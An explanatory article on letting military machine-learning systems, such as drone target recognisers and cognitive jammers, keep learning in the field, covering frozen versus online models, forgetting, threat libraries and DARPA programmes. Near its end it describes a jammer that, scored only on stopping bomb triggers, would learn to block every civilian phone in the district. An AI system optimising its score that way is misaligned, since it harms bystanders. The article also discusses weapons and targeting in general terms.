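# The debate over letting military systems keep learning during operations

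## What does it mean for a military system to learn during operations?

Armed forces use machine learning in drones, intelligence software and planning tools. In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from examples, so engineers do not have to write out every rule. Engineers can end this learning before the system is fielded, test the result and field a *frozen model*, which stays the same until they issue a new version. Or they can field a model that keeps changing based on what it encounters in use. Engineers call this *online learning*, though the term does not refer to the internet.

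The choice matters because almost everything a military knows about a system before a battle comes from one version of it. Testers measure that version, crews practise with it, and lawyers examine it in a legal review, in which a state assesses whether a new weapon would be unlawful. A model that changes afterwards may suit the battlefield better, since an enemy can change its camouflage faster than a developer can issue software. It may also become a version that nobody has tested. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and people in those talks have often meant different things by "learning". The same choice arises for decision aids, software that informs or recommends military decisions that a person then makes.

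### Training, parameters and inference

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. The most common type today is the neural network. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer for diplomats by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that signals pass through a network's layers of connected artificial neurons and come out as an answer, and that the network learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Those strengths are parameters. In a drone's target recogniser, the pixels of a camera image go in and a label such as "tank" or "lorry" comes out.

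In *training*, developers feed in images whose correct labels they know, compare each answer with the label, and adjust the parameters to bring the next answer closer. *Inference* is running the function on a new image without changing the parameters. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes the usual sequence in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), in which a training phase produces the model and the algorithm then applies it to sensor data in a deployment phase.

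Training a system takes far more computing power than running it once trained, which is called inference. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, needed 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games and another 64 to train its network, but only 4 to play, according to UNIDIR. A small drone may therefore be able to carry enough chips for inference but not for a full training run. However, a single small adjustment takes far less computing power than a full run, so the limits of the chips alone do not rule out some learning on board.

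Most training of neural networks consists of repeating one line of arithmetic:

*new parameters = old parameters − step size × error gradient*

The error gradient gives, for each parameter, how steeply the error would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the error, and the step size sets how far.

Suppose the drone's recogniser had just one parameter, 0.40, and one input, the heat contrast of an object against the ground. It multiplies the two and reports a tank if the score is above 0.70. An object with a contrast of 2.0 scores 0.80, so the drone reports a tank. The object is really a heated decoy, and the right score for it was 0. If the measure of error is half the square of the miss, the gradient is the miss times the input, 0.80 × 2.0 = 1.60. With a step size of 0.05, the rule gives:

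*0.40 − 0.05 × 1.60 = 0.32*

The decoy now scores 0.64 and raises no alarm. But the update also lowers the score of a real tank with a contrast of 2.1 from 0.84 to 0.67, so the drone misses it. A real recogniser has millions of parameters and can separate cases that this toy model cannot, but correcting its response to one object still changes its response to others.

A frozen model keeps the parameter at 0.40 on this flight and every later one, however many decoys the drone meets, whereas online learning continues to update it during operations.

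### Why the field is harder to learn from than the laboratory

The usual reason for wanting a model to change after fielding is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it encounters in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a targeting model trained on forest images misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In the second, developers train a model on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe, and as they keep tuning it to do well there, they weaken its performance in the tropics without noticing. The paper also uses "drift" to mean a fall in performance after fielding. A frozen model can drift in this sense because the conditions around it can change while its parameters stay the same.

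Online learning could in principle close such a gap, provided that the system gets feedback on its errors. This requires *ground truth*, which is reliable knowledge of the right answer to compare with the system's output. In the laboratory, people supply it by labelling data. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image recognisers, holds over 14 million pictures with human labels. On a battlefield, there is seldom anyone close enough to a vehicle to confirm what it was, and footage of a burning wreck may not be enough to identify it. A system can instead use an operator's corrections, a second sensor, or its own most confident answers, which it then treats as correct.

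The last of these can go badly wrong, as the toy recogniser shows. If an automatic check wrongly records the decoy as a genuine tank, with a right score of 1, the miss becomes −0.20 and the gradient −0.40. The rule then works as designed and raises the parameter to 0.42, which increases the decoy's score from 0.80 to 0.84.

Even when every label is right, a neural network that trains on a new task generally loses the ability to do the old one, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. In 2018, UNIDIR described it as a major limitation that researchers were still working on. The drone that missed the tank after learning about decoys showed this effect on a very small scale. A recogniser that updates itself for a month in the desert may become worse at recognising objects in forests, and its crew would have no reason to suspect this until they flew over one.

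### From fixed rules to changing models

Several arrangements fall between a system that never changes and one that changes itself in flight, and a military could field the same drone under any of them.

*Adaptation without learning*, at the near end of the range, is a change of behaviour under fixed rules. In many air defence systems, for example, a sensor detects an incoming object and the weapon fires if the object's speed and trajectory fall within set ranges. The ICRC also describes a more flexible kind, where a user gives a robot a destination and the robot plans its own route from its map and sensors. The drone adapts in this sense when it follows a lorry round a bend or switches from its daylight camera to infrared at dusk. Its position, mode and current track change, and the operator can watch most of this on a screen. The recogniser's parameters do not change, so whoever approved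 the system for service approved these responses along with it. It is hard to tell from the outside whether electronic warfare equipment sold as "cognitive", which works out responses to unfamiliar radar signals, only adapts in this way or also learns.

*In-mission learning* happens when the update rule stays on during the flight. Suppose a drone is looking for tanks that the enemy has covered with a new kind of netting. The recogniser misses the first few, the operator marks them by hand on the video, and the on-board computer adjusts the parameters after each correction. By the fourth hour the drone is finding netted tanks. The operator can see this improvement, but she can't see how the response to buses or ambulances has shifted in the meantime, and an engineer who later opens the log will find a long list of slightly different numbers. The operator approved the labels, and somebody may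 have approved the learning procedure before take-off and put limits on it, but nobody approved the individual parameter changes.

If the drone instead stores its footage and lands with its parameters unchanged, the unit can make a *between-mission update*. Analysts label the netted tanks overnight, a computer on the ground adjusts the model, and the drone flies with the new parameters in the morning. The calculations may be identical to those of an in-flight update, but people have some hours to test the old and new versions on the same images before the drone flies again, and can reject the new one if it has become worse at recognising lorries. A unit could require a signature before each update, or it could let the software install the new parameters without review.

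Learning can also be *shared across a fleet*. In one common scheme, each platform computes its own update, and a server averages the results and sends the average back to all. Suppose three drones carry the toy recogniser. The first has encountered the decoy with the correct label and is at 0.32, the second has encountered it with the false label and is at 0.42, and the third has not encountered it and is at 0.40. The server sends all three the average, 0.38, so the third drone's recogniser changes because of events it never recorded. The decoy now scores 0.76 on every drone, so the first has lost its correction. Whoever runs the server can see the combined change and could hold it back for approval, but a crew in the field may see only a new version number. If the drones exchange updates directly with each other, there may be no single place where anyone could inspect the combined change.

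In *central retraining and reissue*, the developer gathers recordings from many units, labels them, trains a new version, tests it and releases it to everyone. This can alter the recogniser far more than a night's adjustment at a forward base, since the developer may replace every parameter. But the change has a date and a version number, the developer and the testers can examine it before release, and some authority decides whether to accept it. Between releases the drone flies with a frozen model, so a frozen system can still learn from war, but only through the developer's updates.

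Language models do not fit neatly into any of this. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces its answer from its parameters and its *context*, the text it receives along with the request. Many products built on such models also keep a *memory* of notes that the software saves from earlier sessions and places in the context later. Suppose the drone's recogniser passes its images to a model that reads both pictures and text, and the system has saved the note "white vans at the northern crossing were ambulances". The next white van there may get a different label from the one it would have got before the note was saved. The parameters have not changed, so an inspector who compared the parameter file with the tested version would find no difference. In one respect this change is easier to see than a change of parameters, because anyone with access can read the note,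 but the note does not show how much it will affect the next answer. The software writes such notes without anyone's approval unless its designers have required it. This arrangement is more likely in decision aids than in weapons.

### Definitions that turn on learning

The most common definition sorts systems by when they learn. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes offline learning, which happens during training, from online learning, which happens during use. Lawyers who write about weapons reviews draw the same line, because a review before fielding can examine a finished model but can only forecast how an unfinished one will turn out. Some also separate learning that only improves how a system does its existing task from other kinds of learning. On this view, a weapon built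 to locate and shoot a certain kind of target could learn to aim further ahead of a moving one without a new review, as long as the improvement added no legal risk. It would need a new review if it learned to fire closer to civilians than its reviewers had assumed. This distinction is less useful to engineers than to lawyers, because the system uses the same update rule whether it is learning to aim better or to choose targets less strictly.

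Philosophers of artificial agents focus on what changes rather than when, and separate an agent's *internal states* from the *transition rules* by which it moves between them. Under one definition built from these terms, an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own states in pursuit of a goal without another agent intervening. It counts as adapting only if it can also change its transition rules. For example, a drone that switches to infrared at dusk has changed state under a fixed rule, while one that has come to treat netted shapes as tanks has changed the rule.

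This is a cleaner test than one based on timing, and it allows a weapon to be autonomous without learning anything. The result depends on how the parameters are classified. If they belong to the rule that turns images into labels, every online update changes that rule. But a network's parameters at a given moment can also be described as part of its state, in which case the drone that learns in flight has only moved between states under a fixed learning algorithm. The first reading is the sensible one for testing and approval, because testers certify how the recogniser responds to images. Stored memory is hard to classify for the same reason, since the note about white vans looks like a state but works like a rule.

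An older definition avoids the puzzle by being very broad. Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist whom SIPRI quotes, held that a machine learns whenever it "changes its structure, program, or data" in a way that improves its expected future performance. The white-van note would count as learning if it improved expected performance. Nilsson thought that some such changes, like adding a record to a database, were not much better understood for being called learning.

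Other definitions are very narrow. China's 2018 criterion of "evolution" requires a device to expand its capabilities beyond human expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such a threshold excludes most systems now in use or close to it. Their own test covers machine learning that a system needs in order to function and that contributes to decisions about force, so it includes frozen models. That is reasonable if the worry is brittle or opaque targeting, but it does not isolate the problem of a model that changes after testing. Their term "adaptivity" does not isolate it either, because it means shifts of behaviour in response to new inputs, and even a frozen recogniser does this when it labels one picture "lorry" and the next "tank".

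Much of the confusion comes from the word "self-learning", which often means no more than "trained by machine learning". The ICRC defines machine learning systems as ones that are trained on, and learn from, data, which includes a model whose learning ended two years before it was fielded. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps what works, is even easier to misunderstand. UNIDIR describes it as learning by interacting with an environment, which sounds like something a weapon would do in the field. AlphaZero's environment was a long run of simulated games against itself, all played before the trained program met an opponent. SIPRI noticed in 2017 that some CCW delegates were unclear about what machine learning was, and recommended that the talks clarify the difference between offline and online learning. When a brochure or diplomatic statement calls a weapon self-learning,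 the important question is whether its parameters, or anything else that steers its choice of targets, can change after it enters service.

### Does any fielded weapon do this?

The firmest public statement, now old, is SIPRI's finding that target-recognition software had "no capability to learn new target signatures once deployed". The software compared sensor readings with a stored library of signatures. SIPRI's dataset covered 381 military systems, 175 of them weapons, and at least 154 of the 381 used autonomy to support targeting. SIPRI also reported that machine learning in weapons had not got beyond experimental research, and thought it unlikely to enter deployed systems in the near future unless engineers solved the problem of verifying systems that learn, especially those that learn online.

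That forecast has not held for machine learning in general. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list more than a dozen AI-enabled military systems as deployed by 2024, including the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting. Their table gives each system's purpose and whether it is in service, but not whether it changes its targeting model during a mission.

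There are signs of demand for military systems that learn during operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons* quotes Heather Roff, a researcher who had compiled data on existing weapons, on a push for systems able "to adapt, to learn, and to change or update plans while deployed". She was describing a direction of development, and a system can update its plans without learning.

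So neither survey identifies a fielded weapon that changes its targeting model during a mission, but this evidence is limited. SIPRI left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, relied on press releases, trade guides and other public material, and stopped collecting data in 2017. The 2025 list is a set of examples with publicly documented capabilities. A military that had such a weapon would have good reason to keep it secret, and outsiders could hardly detect the learning by watching, since film of a drone striking a netted tank looks the same whether the recogniser learned about the netting that morning or had been trained on it before delivery. It is reasonable to conclude that none of the systems SIPRI examined in 2017 learned targets during missions, and that public evidence since then shows no case but cannot rule one out.

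## Which military systems already adapt in the field?

Electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals, is the clearest practical case of military equipment adapting to a changing enemy. New software can change a modern radar's signal between flights, and an aircraft that fails to recognise the new signal may fly into missile range without warning. Air forces mostly respond on the ground, by updating a stored list of signals. Since 2010, American engineers have also tried to build jammers that find ways to counter new signals in flight, by trial and error.

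### The threat library

A radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio pulses and detecting their echoes. A radar warning receiver on the aircraft picks up these pulses and measures features such as their frequency and spacing. It then compares these measurements with a pre-loaded database of known threats, as Breaking Defense's *New plug-and-play AI can protect pilots of non-stealth planes* (2025) explains, and warns the pilot if it finds a match. A jammer, which transmits signals to blind or mislead a radar, depends on the same kind of database. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, current airborne systems must identify a radar before they can select the countermeasure that engineers programmed for it in advance.

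Suppose the library lists a missile radar that transmits at 9.2 gigahertz and sends a pulse every 500 microseconds. Changing either figure once meant physically modifying the radar. The owner of a digital radar can change both by loading new code. The pulses then match either no entry in the library or the entry for something harmless. Damon Plyler, an engineer at SwRI, an American research contractor, calls the library "the limit of our information".

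When F-35s, the US Air Force's most advanced fighters, flew along NATO's eastern edge in early 2022, their crews knew from intelligence reports where a Russian-made SA-20 air defence system was, but the jet did not identify it. Colonel Craig Andrle, whose wing flew the missions, suggested in Defense News (2023) that the SA-20 was in a "war reserve mode", a way of operating that its owner hides in peacetime. The aircraft flagged the object, and troops updated the data and loaded them back into the jet.

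The Air Force calls its libraries Mission Data Files, and the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in Florida writes them for about 70 systems. Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) describes the cycle. A frontline unit sends recordings of a new signal to the wing, where analysts and software work out how existing equipment can counter it. The wing then writes a new file in each aircraft type's format and sends it to units around the world, which load it before they next fly. These updates happen between missions with human approval, and they need not involve machine learning.

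The Air Force historically reprogrammed perhaps once or twice a year, according to Colonel Larry Fenner, who took over the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in 2024 and was quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. His predecessor, Colonel Joshua Koslov, described a quarterly schedule for F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers, and in 2023 set a goal of delivering updates within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat. By June 2024, he said more than half of the 70 systems were at or under three hours (C4ISRNET, 2024). Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) reports that updates for older aircraft can still take months. The wing's own *Dominate the spectrum* says it took two weeks to work out an unfamiliar system on Ukraine's F-16s, which a director there called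 "unheard of".

The three-hour figure comes from the wing's commander, who meant it only for the most dangerous threats. He also said in 2023 that the Air Force had no way to move terabytes of recordings from the front that fast. A new file also has no effect until someone loads it. At a Red Flag exercise, a unit of older fighters "lost" several aircraft to a simulated threat missing from its files. The wing sent a corrected file in time for the next mission, but the unit did not know it had arrived, flew without it and lost again.

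Sending the file to an aircraft already in the air would save more time. Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* reports a proof-of-concept test in which an E-3G radar plane received updates this way. The library changed mid-flight, but people on the ground made the change, so the aircraft itself was not learning.

### A loop in place of a library

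Radar researchers came up with the idea of a radar that learns on its own. A conventional radar transmits a fixed signal and studies what comes back. Haykin's *Cognitive radar* (2006) proposed adding signal processing that learns from the radar's surroundings, and feeding information from the receiver back to the transmitter so that each echo could help shape the next pulse. In *Cognition is the key to the next generation of radar systems* (2009), Haykin wrote that he got the idea from the echolocation of bats, which call faster as they close in on an insect. *A short chirp*, from the German radar institute Fraunhofer FHR, argues that modern electronics would already allow such a radar and describes a laboratory system for it.

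A radar that could change its signal in response to jamming would leave a jammer with little use for a file written the week before. DARPA therefore sought to make the jammer adapt too. Its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) programme set out to build airborne systems that counter unknown radars in real time. Engineers call the wider field *cognitive electronic warfare*.

The loop begins when the equipment isolates the unknown radar's pulses from the other hostile, friendly and neutral signals in the air. It then characterises the radar from the pattern of its pulses, determining, for example, whether it is searching a wide area or tracking one aircraft for a missile. It chooses or constructs a countermeasure and transmits it. The equipment monitors what the radar transmits next to judge the effect, because it can't observe the radar's internal workings. If a radar that had been tracking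 the aircraft goes back to searching, the jamming has probably worked. The software then compares this result with the one it had predicted and adjusts its predictions for the next attempt.

Only the last step involves learning, because the result of one attempt changes how the software chooses the next. The other steps could run on fixed rules.

### Forty attempts against an unknown radar

Statisticians call this kind of choice a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Coins spent on poor machines are mostly wasted, but the gambler has to try different machines to find the best one.

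Suppose a jammer has four techniques. Spot jamming concentrates power on a single frequency, and barrage jamming spreads it across many (IEEE, *Radar countermeasures*). The other two are forms of deception jamming, which returns altered copies of the radar's pulses so that the radar computes a false distance or speed. Each attempt lasts one second and succeeds if the radar loses track of the aircraft. The jammer has time for 40 attempts and starts by trying each technique five times. The success rates in this example are invented, and the jammer has no access to them.

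| Technique | True success rate | First five attempts | Jammer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot jamming | 10% | 0 successes | 0% |
| Barrage jamming | 30% | 1 success | 20% |
| False distance | 70% | 3 successes | 60% |
| False speed | 50% | 4 successes | 80% |

The worse technique has the better record so far, by luck. If the jammer stopped learning here and used false speed for the remaining 20 attempts, it could expect 10 successes, against 14 with false distance. If it keeps updating its estimates, it can recover. Suppose false speed works only twice in the next six attempts. Its record is then 6 out of 11, or 55%, below the 60% for false distance, so the jammer switches. If it stays with false distance for the last 14 attempts, it can expect about 10 more successes, for about 20 in all.

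A jammer with the right technique in its library from the start could expect 28. Most of the gap comes from the opening round, where the learning jammer used 15 of its 20 attempts on inferior techniques. A shorter round would have used fewer attempts on them but given less reliable estimates. Even with five attempts per technique, and ties broken at random, the learning jammer would pick the best technique after the opening round only about 70% of the time.

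The jammer could also have got stuck on false speed. If false distance had succeeded only once in the opening round instead of three times, the jammer would have estimated its success rate at 20%. False speed really works half the time, so its record would probably never have dropped that low, and the jammer would never have retried false distance and discovered the mistake. Practical methods therefore occasionally retry techniques that have had few attempts, even if their records are poor, and accept some extra failures as a result.

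At the end, the jammer has four estimates about one radar in one mode. If the radar's crew switch modes at the thirtieth attempt, those estimates may no longer be accurate, and a clever crew might fake a lost track to mislead the jammer. Each failed attempt lasts a second, during which the radar may be guiding a missile at the pilot. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, a lecture on AI for radio-frequency equipment, Haigh (2026) warns that "rare modes may be lethal before we have multiple observations".

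### Learning from very few examples

Real equipment also has far more than four options. Karen Haigh, an engineer who has worked on AI in embedded equipment for over 30 years, counts more than 1,000 controllable parameters in a single transceiver. Just ten on-off settings give 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination five times, at one second per test, would take about 85 minutes.

The jammer therefore needs a model that predicts how well an untried setting will work from the few it has tried. Haigh illustrates this with charts of nine countermeasures in several radio environments. The system has measured only some of the combinations, and the model estimates the rest. Haigh and Andrusenko argue in *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* (2021) that the system has to learn during the mission, because no laboratory can reproduce all the conditions it will meet. They reject the most common form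 of reinforcement learning for this because it needs too many trials and too much computing.

Haigh and Andrusenko prefer *support vector machines*, an older and lighter method that bases its predictions on a few informative examples. They say it can learn from a single example and run in under a millisecond on small processors. Their main example is the BBN Strategy Optimiser, which protects a radio network against jamming. One part predicts how each protective strategy would perform and picks the best. The other part learns the models used for those predictions, and the first part can trigger retraining mid-mission. They call it the first known system for protecting communications to use machine learning in this way, and say it performed well even when it began with no training data. They give no figures for this in the article, and Haigh has worked for Raytheon BBN, so an independent test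 would be stronger evidence.

A deep neural network can recognise patterns in raw signals that a lighter method would miss, but it can't learn online from one example. Haigh proposes combining the two methods. Engineers would train the network before the mission and freeze all its parameters except those in the last layer, which turns the patterns into a final answer and would keep learning in flight. A buyer who asked only whether the model was frozen could get a misleading answer, because part of it would still be learning.

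### What has flown and what is in service

DARPA has tested the whole loop in flight against radios. It opened its Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare programme (BLADE) to bidders in July 2010, according to *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2010). The targets were battlefield radios, command networks and radio triggers such as the mobile phones that set off improvised bombs. DARPA's *BLADE* page describes software that would build new countermeasures in the field and judge them by observable changes in the threat. Engineers had previously built countermeasures by hand in a laboratory. The programme culminated in a flight demonstration in February 2016, according to Defense News (2016). Lockheed Martin (2016), a contractor on BLADE, said the system countered advanced communications in "minutes, not months". Even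 if true, that is much slower than the one-second attempts in the example above. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

ARC, the sister programme against radars, began in July 2012. Iriarte's (2016) *DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures project moves to Phase 3* reported that BAE Systems held ARC contracts worth a total of $35.5 million by November 2016. The company said it had countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment, where a simulated radar reacts to the jamming. According to Mönch's *DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*, the next phase was to prepare the technology for aircraft such as fifth-generation fighters. Whether the technology ever reached one is not public. The Air Force keeps the full extent of the electronic warfare equipment on the F-35, a fifth-generation fighter, highly classified.

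In 2023 Koslov, the commander responsible for reprogramming, said that a jammer that reprograms itself at the front was "pretty far away" and that people would have to stay in the process until then.

The best-documented AI product to reach aircraft since then only identifies signals. Raytheon's Cognitive Algorithm Deployment System (CADS) is a circuit card that slots into a warning receiver already installed on more than 600 older aircraft, and it analyses signals that are not in the library. Raytheon flew it on its own test aircraft and on an Air National Guard F-16. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that in February 2025 the company expected the Air Force to start buying it that year. A supplier, Deepwave (2026), said in March 2026 that it had delivered the first production units and that the Air National Guard had deployed CADS on its F-16s. This is a vendor's claim, although its press release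 also quotes an Air Force officer praising the collaboration.

The War Zone's *AI-Enabled Cognitive Electronic Warfare Capability Plugs Into F-16's Existing Radar Warning Receiver* (2025) treats CADS as the emergence of cognitive electronic warfare. But the card does not jam anything, and the Raytheon executive in charge of it said he was still looking at electronic attack. Raytheon and Deepwave also do not claim in their accounts that its algorithms learn in flight. A frozen model can also classify an unfamiliar signal if it resembles those the model was trained on.

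Lockheed Martin's Project Overwatch involves learning, but only on the ground. In a company-funded test over Nevada, announced in February 2026, an AI model on an F-35 identified the sources of ambiguous signals for the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin, after the aircraft landed, engineers used an automated tool to label new signals, retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight. The Mission Data File is also updated between missions, but the wing's analysts edit a list rather than retrain a model. At a test range, engineers can check the labels against a record of which transmitters were on, but they will seldom have such a record for a radar in enemy territory.

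Other work is at an earlier stage. SwRI has a $6.4 million award to develop software that groups and identifies new radar signals. L3Harris and Shield AI have demonstrated autonomous electronic warfare with uncrewed aircraft, but only in a simulation that included real hardware. Taylor (2026) reports in *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI* that they planned live flights for later that year. Public evidence therefore indicates that learning in routine service still happens between flights, mostly at a base in Florida. BLADE has learned during missions in flight tests, and secrecy may hide further progress.

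### Why jamming draws less objection than targeting

The UN talks on autonomous weapons cover lethal systems, so they mostly leave out jammers. A jammer fires nothing, and the harm from a badly chosen technique usually ends when the transmitter stops. A jammer can also get feedback within seconds, whereas a system that recognises vehicles may never get any. Testers can examine a short list of jamming techniques more easily than everything a camera might see. Some officers and engineers still object. In Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, Haigh complains that many people are too quick to say they will never let AI make decisions in the field.

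The argument from feedback is strongest for equipment that protects its own side's communications. The BBN system can measure directly whether messages on its own network are getting through. A jammer attacking an enemy radar has only indirect evidence of whether the jamming works, and even professional testers find this hard to judge. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'* describes a review by the Pentagon's test office of flights of a new electronic warfare suite on F-15s between August 2023 and January 2024. The office found the data inadequate for judging the jamming, partly because nobody had collected comparison data without the suite. A jammer that learns in flight also lacks this comparison, so if the radar loses the aircraft, the cause may be the jamming or the pilot's turn behind a hill.

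A jammer whose software can adjust 1,000 parameters has a large set of possible actions. Restricting it to four approved techniques would make it easier to test, but might leave it unable to counter a new radar, which was the reason for letting it learn.

Electronic warfare is also closer to lethal force than it looks. Koslov told an Air Force conference that his service's approach was "to use the spectrum to kill faster". During the 2022 flights, the F-35s located and identified missile sites and passed the information to the rest of the coalition, which in a war could use it to choose targets. The software would then be a decision aid for targeting, even if its developers sold it as electronic warfare. If an update caused such an aircraft to mislabel a signal, a missile could hit the wrong transmitter.

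The jamming can also affect allies and civilians. An allied ship's radar with new software is missing from an old library, just as an enemy's new radar is, so a jammer that mistakes it for an enemy's could use its 40 attempts to learn how best to blind an ally. The mobile phones that BLADE was meant to jam use the same networks as everyone else's. If designers score the software only on whether the bomb trigger stops working, it gets the highest score for blocking every phone in the district and will learn to do so again. Designers can penalize harm to others, but only harm that the software can detect. A jammer can learn something about its effect on an enemy radar from the radar's next transmissions, but the satellite navigation receiver in a passing airliner doesn't transmit, so the jammer could not detect that the receiver had stopped working.

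## What would be gained by adapting faster than retraining allows?

The main argument for letting a military system learn in use is that it could adapt before a retrained model arrives. Enemy soldiers can cover their tanks with new netting or build a new kind of decoy in an afternoon, while a retrained model may take weeks to reach the front. Jamming may block the link that would carry the new version, and an undersea drone may have no contact with its base for a whole patrol. Distribution shift, such as a move into new terrain, can also make the model less accurate without any enemy action.

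Freezing a model also lets the enemy practise against it. Troops who capture one drone intact can test different netting on a lorry in front of its camera until the recogniser stops reporting the lorry. The netting will then work against every drone that carries the same version. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) mention attacks that beat strong Go programs by using a strategy the programs had rarely encountered. They warn that such attacks are getting harder to anticipate because an adversary can now use AI to search for weaknesses.

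### How often would the model be out of date?

Suppose the enemy changes something important every T days, and the developer needs L days to notice the change, collect and label examples, and retrain, test and deliver the model. If L is shorter than T, the fielded model is out of date for the first L days of each period, or L/T of the time. If L is at least T, the model is always out of date, because by the time each update arrives, the enemy has changed again.

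| Time to update (L) | Enemy changes every 30 days | Every day | Every 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 hours | 0.4% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 0.02% | 0.7% | 8% |

Two of these rows match the two weeks that American electronic warfare specialists spent on Ukraine's F-16s and their three-hour goal for urgent threats. The ten-minute row represents a system that learns in flight, which also needs some time to encounter examples of the change.

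Being out of date matters only if it lowers performance. Suppose a recogniser finds 90% of tanks when it is current and 60% when it is out of date. If the enemy changes monthly, the recogniser would find an average of 76% if each update took two weeks and 89% if it took one day. Learning in flight would raise the average to just under 90%, so one-day retraining on the ground would provide 13 of the 14 percentage points that could be gained over two-week updates. Ukrainian drone makers already update their software quickly in response to Russian jamming, and the Pentagon's 2026 push for faster model deployment also aims to shorten the delay.

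The updates a system makes in flight must also be as good as the developer's retraining. If hasty updates based on poor labels kept the system at 88%, it would perform slightly worse than a frozen model that the developer replaced within a day.

Central retraining can't help when the enemy changes faster than updates can arrive. An air defence crew might switch radar modes halfway through a raid, or troops might uncover decoys once the first drones have passed. If changes come every two hours and an update takes three hours, the frozen recogniser is always out of date and finds 60% of tanks. The one that learns in flight averages about 86%, even if it never does better than 88%.

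Lost communications have a similar effect. If an undersea drone on a 30-day patrol without contact meets a new decoy on day 5, it keeps its old model for the other 25 days, even if the developer finishes an update overnight.

The L/T formula also gives every day equal weight, but an enemy can save a change for the day it matters most. If an army introduces a new decoy on the first day of an offensive and then changes nothing for a year, a model that takes one day to update is out of date for only 0.3% of the year, but it is out of date when the offensive begins. Armies keep war reserve modes for their radars for the same reason. The risk of such a surprise is probably the best argument for learning during a mission, although a force could also prepare by fielding several different frozen models, so that a decoy that fools one is less likely to fool the others.

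### What the advocates have argued

DARPA has funded the most prominent work on systems that keep learning during operations. In DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), Hava Siegelmann, manager of its new Lifelong Learning Machines programme, objected that engineers had to take a system out of service and retrain it for each new kind of situation, which she called "just not scalable". The programme sought machines that would learn from experience within limits they could not override. In DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019), she predicted that fixed methods would "quickly give way to systems capable of learning in the field". As far as is publicly known, no weapon in service yet learns new targets this way.

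A second DARPA programme, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), ran from 2019 to 2023 and dealt with sudden surprises. Its manager, Ted Senator, asked people to imagine the rules of chess changing in the middle of a game. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), he also gave a reason other than speed for learning in use. Developers of driverless cars could draw on tens of millions of miles of driving on roads with known rules. Senator thought it impractical to gather comparable data for military vehicles driving off-road in hostile territory, let alone for autonomous aircraft and ships. If he was right, shortening L would not be enough, because the developer would have too little data to retrain on.

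Senator was also one of Holder's co-authors on the 2025 review. They contrast their goal with how driverless-car companies work, collecting data from many cars and then having developers issue a new version. They want systems that would recognise a change and adapt to it "by themselves and in real time".

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, expected the Pentagon to make increasing use of "software that learns and adapts". It wrote that operators would have to stop expecting weapons that "just work" out of the box and put time into shaping their own version, which would then suit their mission better. But the board also wrote that when an autonomous system has little or no communication, it must "reliably behave in known ways". Lost communications therefore support the case for learning during operations, because updates can't reach the system,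 but also the case against it, because no one can correct a system that has learned something wrong.

### What the experiments measured

Most of the published results come from simulators. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) reports the evaluation of Lifelong Learning Machines. Five teams built learning systems for the strategy game StarCraft II and for simulations of household robots, drones, road vehicles and exploration. Each system worked through a series of tasks, and evaluators tested it on old and new tasks between periods of learning.

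In 13 of 18 configurations, learning one task gave a head start on another. Only 3 met the standard for keeping old skills, although that standard counted any forgetting as a failure. Across the programme's five measures, the systems passed 52 of 90 tests according to the paper's text, or 45 of 85 according to one table caption.

The closest match to a military target recogniser was a simulated drone from Teledyne, which learned to recognise emergency vehicles and traffic equipment at different times of day. It met the standard on all five measures and performed about 3% better than systems each trained on a single task. But it had to distinguish only two or three types of object in each group, and it could detect a change of task only when the tasks looked clearly different. None of the five measures compares a learning system with a frozen model given the best available training before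 fielding, which is the comparison a commander would need.

The evaluation also showed how hard it is to set the balance between learning and remembering. HRL Laboratories built a system that drove a simulated car and motorcycle and had a mechanism to protect what it had already learned. When the team cut the mechanism's strength to a tenth, the system kept its old skills better, perhaps because it was no longer protecting poor early solutions. But its score for learning efficiently fell by about half. Engineers would have to choose such a setting before a mission without knowing which tasks the system would face.

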